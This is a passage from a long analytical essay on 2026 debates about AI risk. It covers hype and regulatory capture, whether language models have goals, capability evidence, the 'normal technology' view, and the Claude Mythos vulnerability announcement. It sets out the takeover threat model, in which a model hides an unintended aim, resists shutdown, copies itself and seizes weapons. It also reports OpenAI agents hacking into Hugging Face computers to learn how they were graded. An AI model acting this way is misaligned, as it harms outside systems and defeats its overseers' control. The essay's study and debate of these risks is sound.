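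None of this requires anyone to be lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio thinks the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends them to, and he accepts that the risks can also be real. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing AI doom as a story the industry has imposed. The industry has spread the story and may well profit from it, but Seymour's history indicates that the industry did not invent it. He traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015, years before it had a chatbot to sell.

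People can also object to the hype because they think the danger is real. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, compares the extinction warnings with a long list of failed predictions by technology executives, such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years. Jones complains that he can no longer tell whether a new catastrophe in the news is real or a company is about to sell shares. Yet he calls the existential threat "very real", and mentions rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure. He thinks exaggeration makes people less likely to respond to those risks.

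### What the talk of extinction crowds out

Besides the military use of AI, Sarah Shoker's complaint about distraction, in ABC News, covers mass surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres, and incidents in which AI systems hacked outside computers. These three issues are more awkward for Silicon Valley than a threat that has not yet arrived.

The hacking incidents don't fit well in that list. They are a present harm, but they are also Amodei's main evidence that the industry should slow down, so a warning about losing control of AI draws attention to them.

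Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the case at length in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, February 2024). They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care among AI's harms. Much of the article is about work. They say that software that manages employees makes wage theft routine, and that contractors do repetitive and often traumatic labelling to keep chatbots from producing the worst material. They also say that some employers lay people off, then rehire them for less to correct the machine's output.

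Bender and Hanna think talk of extinction helps companies avoid dealing with the harms AI is already causing. In the summer of 2023, AI executives met President Joe Biden and made voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks". Bender and Hanna call these commitments toothless and say they hinted at a theoretical apocalypse instead of existing harms. According to Scroll.in, their later book, *The AI Con*, argues that people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring doom share an almost religious faith in the technology's power. The book also argues that while these two groups dominate the debate, the companies keep control of what happens next.

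Branko Marcetic connects hype to harm more directly in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argues that overstating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and that people who don't know the technology well are then more likely to accept its wrong answers. If so, the exaggeration does harm even if it doesn't distract from anything else.

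Critics who make the distraction argument assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. This is plausible for a busy legislature or a newspaper with one technology reporter. But they do not measure the effect, and public opinion in September 2026 does not obviously fit it. RTL Today reported that data centres became a major issue in the American midterm elections in the same weeks as the extinction warnings. Public concern about one aspect of AI may make people more interested in the others.

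Some of the remedies also overlap. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's models could check them for discrimination as well as hacking ability. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press has missed the deadlier problem: America's public-interest regulators no longer function. People who fear extinction should worry about that too, since they would need those regulators most.

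Other writers on the left think their own side has been too dismissive. Eight days before publishing Seymour's piece, Jacobin ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats the dangers as real and argues that managing them will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has ceded the debate to the right by refusing to engage seriously with the technology.

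### Rules that suit the companies

The main suspicion on the political right is that frightened voters will accept rules that protect the largest AI companies. The best-known version comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers. He describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September panic was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the coming elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

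The mention of open-source AI points to a real economic motive, because free models that anyone can download take business from companies that sell access to secret ones. If a new law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing and audits, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half. A law could also require developers to monitor their users and withdraw a model that proves dangerous, which developers can't do once they have released the model's weights. A large company might sincerely support both rules and still benefit from them.

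Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, argues that AI companies are funding the campaign for their own regulation. The worry extends beyond Trump's supporters. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, sees a more immediate danger in the people building AI deciding how they are governed than in any machine. He objects to who makes the rules, so a law that the companies disliked could satisfy him, whereas Sacks and Trump oppose new rules altogether.

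Trump's position fits poorly with the capture argument. He called the danger a hoax and asked why AI firms wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A company seeking capture wants rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. If regulation would bankrupt the companies, as Trump said, their support for it is hard to explain as self-interest. His own explanation was that talk of the danger was designed to help China.

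*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News, Coxon wanted a pause in development, which the companies did not necessarily want, but they saw his post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. On this account, the companies exploited his warning but need not have arranged it.

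Sacks has a better point about the call to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why the companies would need the government's permission. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone gives up the lead. That is a reason for a company not to slow down alone, but it doesn't show that it can't. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, so at least one developer had slowed some of its work without a new law.

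Regulatory capture can do harm whether or not the models are dangerous. If the models are harmless, captured rules raise prices and keep competitors out for no benefit. Capture may be worse if the models are dangerous, because the public will think it has protection that it lacks. Each proposal is best judged by its details, such as whether it exempts small developers, who appoints the inspectors, and whether the inspectors can stop a release.

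### Whether a language model can have goals

Seymour's essay in Jacobin makes a different kind of argument, about what a language model is. It is the most ambitious of the five arguments because, if it were correct, nobody would need to worry about AI turning against people.

He begins with the standard story of how AI could kill everyone. A model's abilities can grow without its aims improving, and training may give it an aim nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off. It would then have a reason to hide that aim until it was strong enough to act. Almost any aim would also give it reasons to protect itself, prevent changes to its objectives, become more capable and acquire resources. Eventually it might copy itself to other computers or take control of weapons.

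Seymour objects to the word "aim". He thinks a language model doesn't have goals any more than a thermostat does. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs each time someone uses it, has no inner life and is inactive between uses. When researchers say that a model wants something, they are taking what philosophers call the "intentional stance", which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and desires because the description predicts its behaviour well. Seymour accepts this as shorthand, but he thinks the word "goal" then only names a regularity in the model's output. For example, one might say that a model's goal in training is to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers.

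He argues that the story of the murderous machine then mistakenly treats this shorthand as a real cause inside the model, one that can produce further goals such as self-preservation. The shorthand can't produce goals, he argues, because it is only a label that observers have attached to a pattern of behaviour.

Salvaggio (2026) gives some support to part of this argument. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* complains that the industry reads intention into everything its models do. Coxon, for example, described the Hugging Face intrusion as part of the models' "general strategy" to understand how their work would be graded. Such language can hide human responsibility. If a program "wanted" to break out, people may forget to ask who connected it to the internet and who was supposed to be watching.

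Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek survival and power. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that supporters have never defined the idea clearly enough to make real predictions, and that on the best reading its predictions are poor. If that is right, a model with an unintended aim might do some damage in pursuing it without trying to take over anything.

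The reply to Seymour is that the danger claim does not require AI systems to have an inner life, only persistent goal-directed behaviour. A system behaves this way if it keeps finding actions that lead to a particular result, even when circumstances change or someone blocks its first attempt. A chess program does this without any desire to win. If its opponent defends against one attack, it finds another, and knowing that the program has no desires does not help the opponent stop it.

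The thermostat is a risky example for Seymour. Its temperature setting is a physical fact about the device, and it does cause the heating to come on. A thermostat can do only one thing, so nobody fears it. But an agent that can write code, search the web and send messages can reach a result in many ways, including some its developers did not think of.

The fact that the model is a fixed function also adds little to the case that these are ordinary products. The weights stay the same while an agent works, but each action changes what the model has to respond to next, so the agent can pursue one task for hours. A computer's processor also follows fixed rules, and it can run a program for years.

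The loss function is less relevant than Seymour suggests. It determines how the weights change during training, but a finished model can answer a question or run an agent without calculating the loss. Developers also deliberately train models to complete tasks, so it would be strange if the models did not work towards results.

Researchers can partly test whether a goal inside a model is a "real cause". Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, borrows the idea of a cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences what it does. The more the AI's actions would have differed without it, the more influence the pattern has. If researchers changed one such computation and an agent stopped pursuing a certain result across many tasks, that computation would be a cause in the ordinary sense, and they would not have to decide whether the agent felt anything.

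This reply refutes the claim that a model cannot be dangerous because it has no goals, but it doesn't show that the story Seymour attacked is true. An agent can pursue one task too aggressively without having a hidden aim that persists across tasks, and it would take further evidence to show that such aims exist and lead models to seek power. The argument about goals also doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because a criminal who asks a model for help with an attack supplies the goal.

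### How capable the models are

Many of these arguments rest on a belief that language models cannot do very much. Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that language models produce fluent text but have no understanding of it, "let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. They also objected that nobody could check OpenAI's claim that its systems solved problems absent from their training data, because the company would not reveal the data. A model that had already seen the answers might look intelligent while only repeating them.

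That was a reasonable objection to the evidence of 2023. It can be avoided by giving a model an unsolved problem, since no training data can contain the solution. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for the results to distinguish them.

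Agents have made similar progress in programming. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more by writing code, running it, finding out why it fails and trying again.

The general claim that these systems have only modest abilities is therefore false. It is false even if the models do not understand what they write, as Bender and Hanna could still argue, because a proof is correct whether or not its author understood it, and a program that breaks into a computer does the same harm either way. Jones also overstated his case when he wrote in October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, since AI was by then doing a growing share of the research that produces new models.

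Models are still much less dependable on open-ended work that nobody can check automatically, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible or a historical source is trustworthy. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to keep improving quickly, wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

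Simple arithmetic helps explain the gap. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one in 50 attempts. Software that can tell a correct proof from a wrong one can then identify it. Without that software, about five of the 50 proofs would be correct, but nobody would know which.

Now suppose an office task has 100 steps and the model does each one correctly 99% of the time. If nobody catches the errors and any error spoils the result, the chance of finishing the task correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same model could therefore seem excellent in the first case but unreliable in this one. Automatic checking also helps during training, because developers can reward huge numbers of correct answers without paying people to read them.

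So Marcetic's warning about hospitals and armies is still serious. A doctor who accepts a model's wrong diagnosis may not discover the error until the patient gets worse, and the model's success in mathematics gives the doctor little reason to trust its diagnosis.

But the gap is less reassuring about some severe harms than others. Someone attacking a computer system quickly learns whether the attempt worked and can usually try again. Making a biological weapon involves slow and expensive physical work, where a mistake may stay hidden for weeks. If models remain poor at work without quick feedback, that should reduce the biological risk more than the cyber risk. An agent's unreliability can also cause accidents.

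### What the product view still has to show

The sales, distraction and capture arguments could all be right even if the technology is extremely dangerous. Rejecting the danger claim still requires evidence that the models' marginal risk is low, for instance that the disputed claims for Mythos are wrong. It also requires evidence that ordinary security measures are enough to stop agents that pursue a result nobody asked for. The point about open-ended work supports rejecting the claim only if severe harm depends on the skills that models lack, and models continue to lack them.

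Calling AI an ordinary product is also a problem because product law relies on the maker being able to recall a faulty product and pay for the damage it has done. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Anyone who thinks existing law is sufficient has to argue that the possible harms are small enough for it to handle.

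If Shoker, Bender and Hanna are right about the harm that AI is doing now, the companies that build it are already unusually consequential. These critics disagree with Amodei about which harms should come first and who should have the power to prevent them. Sacks and Trump's position, however, depends on the models being safe enough to manage without new rules. Evidence that the warnings had a hidden motive, or that a resignation was orchestrated, would not show that the models are that safe.

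## The case that AI is powerful but manageable like earlier technologies

Someone can accept everything AI has achieved in mathematics and programming and still think that societies can handle it with familiar tools. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

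Their argument mainly challenges the claim that developers are unusually consequential. If AI's effects depend mostly on how hospitals, banks and schools use it, and on how well possible victims defend themselves, then developers' decisions matter less than Amodei or Coxon supposes. The essay leaves out military AI, so it does not address Sarah Shoker's complaint about armed forces.

### From a new method to a changed economy

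Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, each with its own speed. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, organisations, laws and working habits adapt, and the largest effects usually come only at this stage.

The first stage can be very fast. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours because it could play against itself and losing did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement, but it took them more than two decades. A mistake on the road can kill someone, so they could expand their tests only gradually.

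Products used for serious decisions can also fail in ways that their makers' tests don't detect. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's predictions used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

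Adaptation takes the longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

This view doesn't depend on AI research slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's opinion of their view. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute it. But one of their examples now looks weaker. In April 2025 they thought AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest, but agents have since taken on much larger programming tasks. The later stages can evidently move quickly where software can check the work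 and mistakes do little harm.

### What the adoption figures measure

AI's effects on the overall economy so far are mostly consistent with the technology spreading gradually. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson pointed out that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

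Adoption surveys can suggest much faster change, depending on what they count. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to measure how much people use AI, and for what. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their guide they add that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they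 are weak evidence about how much people use AI now.

Averages like these are good evidence about jobs and productivity, and about accidents that become more common with use. If few hospitals let AI make diagnoses, few patients can be harmed by its mistakes. But averages are almost useless as evidence about rare, severe harms. Suppose 100 of a country's 160 million workers were using AI to plan a serious attack. A survey of 20,000 workers would have about a 1% chance of including one of them, and that person would be unlikely to mention it.

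National figures also may not show rapid change inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, it will do so first in a handful of firms, too few to change any national average.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens objects more broadly that gradual effects don't imply that AI is continuous with past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Slow adoption so far fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the view that a sudden change will come later.

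### Capability, power and downstream defences

The guide separates the safety argument from the economic argument and says people can reasonably accept one without the other. The safety argument starts from a distinction between capability (what a system can do) and power (its ability to change the world around it). For example, a model may have the skills needed to transfer money, but it gains power when a bank gives it access to accounts.

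Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting the power an AI system gets is more promising than training it to act in people's interests. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate on training because they doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from ordinary engineering, such as giving each program access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic stops. Financial markets added such stops after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part.

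They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to summarise their public profiles, then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Each request looks harmless, and the model has no way to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. These are downstream defences, which operate where someone uses the model's output or at the target of an attack. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be controls on materials and equipment.

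This is a good reason not to rely on refusals alone, but developers have some information that downstream defenders lack. A company that sees one account ask for many steps of an attack has more context than any single request provides. A determined attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or use an open-weight model, so this extra context helps most against careless criminals.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled it. One of their main reasons for doubt is that organisations hand over responsibility gradually. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips,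 its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

The Hugging Face intrusion is awkward for this argument because at least one of the OpenAI models involved did its damage before any customer had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent that can reach other companies' computers is already a form of deployment, and that OpenAI should have limited its access. This reasonably defends their engineering advice, but it makes OpenAI both the developer and the deployer, and the outcome depended heavily on OpenAI's choices.

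"AI as Normal Technology" is also less pessimistic about competition than Amodei is. Firms in mining, meatpacking and aviation once cut corners on safety because other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the firms bear them. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has a reputation for caution and became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. The paper gives social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms cause, so neither customers nor regulators have put the same pressure on the companies. Harm from a cyberattack that used several AI models might be just as hard to trace to one developer.

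### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting who has powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build it, restricting exports of advanced chips or banning open-weight models. Resilience means preparing society to absorb harm and keep working, for example by fixing insecure software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers and setting up early warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly prefer resilience because nonproliferation creates single points of failure.

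Suppose that one barrier stops 95% of attacks, while five independent defences stop half each. Together, the five let through 0.5⁵, or about 3%, slightly less than the single barrier's 5%. If the single barrier fails, every attack gets through, whereas if one of the five fails, only about 6% do. The advantage shrinks if the five tend to fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same underfunded agency.

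Restricting AI to a few companies can create other weaknesses. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw in it exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Restriction also makes the models harder for outsiders to study. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, pgasawa complains that developers decide who may evaluate their systems, what the evaluators may examine, and how much the public learns about it.

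Thompson raises the main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He calls their essay one of the best things he has read about AI and agrees with much of what it says about jobs, but he asks, "what if it's wrong?" He worries that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields, in ways even its developers did not foresee, and he thinks this would justify extraordinary government action. Slow adoption by companies, which may need ten years to reorganise around AI, may not delay an attacker who needs only one capable model and a target.

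Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They say their case about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

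They also admit that when computer worms first appeared, attackers briefly had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

Their own argument about slow adoption weakens this reply. Most defenders have to do the slow work of changing an organisation, which attackers can skip. A hospital replacing its old software has to find the money, train its staff and keep treating patients in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor describe governments' efforts on resilience so far as "underwhelming", and blame the many points where someone can block action in the US system. Even if resilience is the right policy, it gives the public little protection unless governments carry it out.

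They believe that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because nothing in AI is as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon. How useful that delay is depends on how quickly defenders fix vulnerable systems. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about 53% are still exposed after six months. If they fix only 2% a month, about 89% are. A delay achieves little without work on resilience, but it can make that work much more effective.

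Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. They say that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure. They object to heavier controls, such as requiring government approval for each new model or restricting open-weight ones. They argue that such controls would burden companies for crimes other people might commit, and might have to become stricter as the technology spread. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. The restrictions eventually ended, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

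Encryption may be a poor guide to AI if a single attack could kill very many people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two approaches can conflict. Encouraging open-weight models spreads defensive tools and reduces the power of a few companies, but it could release a superintelligence that nobody controls. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, promoting openness more cautiously, and being ready to change course. They do not settle the conflict by estimating the probability of disaster, because they think such estimates have no sound basis.

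### What changed by November 2026

In their first essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that AI might improve itself without limit, but thought AI research would more likely be automated gradually. Five months later, they wrote in their guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They also argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because a better design would not remove the obstacles outside the system. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

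In November 2025 Kapoor and people from the opposing camp published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo helped write. The joint article accepted that alignment was unsolved and supported both independent audits and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

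A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and placed their view on a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. The three think many AI executives take only the power seriously, while many defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. For example, if an executive predicted that AI would soon cure most diseases, a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors would then ask whether trials could safely be faster.

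They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. This concession matters because they had already said that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

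Their own early tests suggest that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In two case studies, they gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the paper's authors to judge the results (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the judges firmly rejected the papers they produced.

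*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. OpenAI says that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and that people are still central to the work, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

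AI can speed up research considerably without replacing researchers. Salvaggio describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace is far less than the tenfold acceleration in Ajeya Cotra's scenario.

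If research does accelerate that much, the argument that obstacles outside the system will slow AI down is much stronger for its benefits than for cyberattacks. A new drug still has to go through trials in human patients, but an attack on a computer network needs no permission, and the network is already connected.

### Powerful companies, whatever the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than catastrophes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, begins with the concentration of power, and argues in *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the power of large technology companies. On this view, developers are unusually consequential because of their money, infrastructure, market share and political influence, and they would be so even if no model could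 help a terrorist.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make this case at length in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). They put US companies' spending on data centres in 2026 at three-quarters of a trillion dollars, but they think the companies want to capture the much larger value that whole industries, from software and design to law, now create. They call the resulting concentration of wealth and power the greatest existential risk facing society today.

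Schneier and Sanders's clearest example is Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people. Local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and the project went ahead. They also describe political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spending millions of dollars on opposite sides of a Democratic primary in New York. Schneier and Sanders think both companies profit from the idea that their products are so powerful that nothing matters more than controlling them.

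This supports the treatment claim without the danger claim. A company that can overrule a town or help choose a legislator has public power, and democracies usually demand some accountability for that, however safe the company's products are. The duties that follow differ from those Amodei proposes. Schneier and Sanders want taxes on AI computing, state regulation, public financing of election campaigns, and AI systems under public control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August, they argue that both companies began as alternatives to unrestrained corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives.

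The argument would apply equally to an oil company or a bank with the same influence, so it doesn't show that AI developers are a special case. It also depends on the developers keeping their influence. Schneier and Sanders themselves suggest that demand for data centres could fall as smaller models improve and people run AI on their own devices. Customers would then need the largest developers less, and those developers would lose some of the power that worries Schneier and Sanders.

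*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while accepting much of the claim that AI is dangerous. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, believes that more capable AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people want to restrict access to it. But he thinks restricting access is letting a few companies decide who may do advanced research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse for users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects mainly that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision.

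Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution with enough computing power, money and access to leading models for independent scientists to work at the frontier. He argues that safety in medicine and aviation improved because many people could find and correct mistakes. But the same access could help someone misuse a model, so a commons would need rules about who could use what. Konwinski also accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that, with less money, its researchers would turn to methods those companies overlook.

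## What current models add to cyberattacks and biological weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor told Thompson that the danger from misuse depends largely on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. This is easiest to study in computer security, where researchers can test models on real software and count the results. Researchers in biology have far fewer results to count because they can't run an experiment in which volunteers try to build a weapon. They measure performance on similar tasks instead, and disagree about how similar those tasks are.

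### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

All large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider crash the program, read private data or take over the machine. Security researchers call these mistakes vulnerabilities, and they call an attack that uses one an exploit. The software's maintainers fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, but users stay exposed until they install it.

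On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux by the time of the announcement.

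Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first, under the name Project Glasswing. Access went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, security professionals who met its conditions could apply for a later version, Mythos 5.1.

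Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine weaknesses into a complete attack, and that this was one of the main reasons for restricting it. Much of the criticism, however, was about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

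### The technical objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told BBC Future in April that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates (how often the model reports flaws that aren't there) or a comparison with existing tools. Without that comparison, nobody could judge how much risk the model adds beyond existing tools.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* pointed out that Anthropic had not confirmed most of the thousands of severe flaws it reported. Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reports that its contractors checked by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in about 90% of them. Anthropic chose both the reports and the people who checked them, which is a more serious weakness than the sample's size. If the 198 were a random selection, the margin of error would be only about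 four percentage points.

The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that a demonstration with "sandboxing" turned off was much easier than a real attack. Sandboxing confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over still can't reach the rest of the computer. He also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors.

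The progress looks incremental on some tests but not on others. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* treats a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% on a security benchmark as steady improvement. But a model that already succeeds two-thirds of the time has little room to improve, and the same rise cuts its failures by about half. The gain was much larger on a harder test. Alderson's *Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe* reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 72.4% of trials, compared with under 1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier evaluation. Alderson adds that this result covers only the innermost layer of the browser's protection, which supports Marcus's first objection.

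### Being shown a flaw and having to find it

The most widely repeated objection was that small, free models could find the same flaws. It came mainly from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models only the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including the smallest model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model explained it fully.

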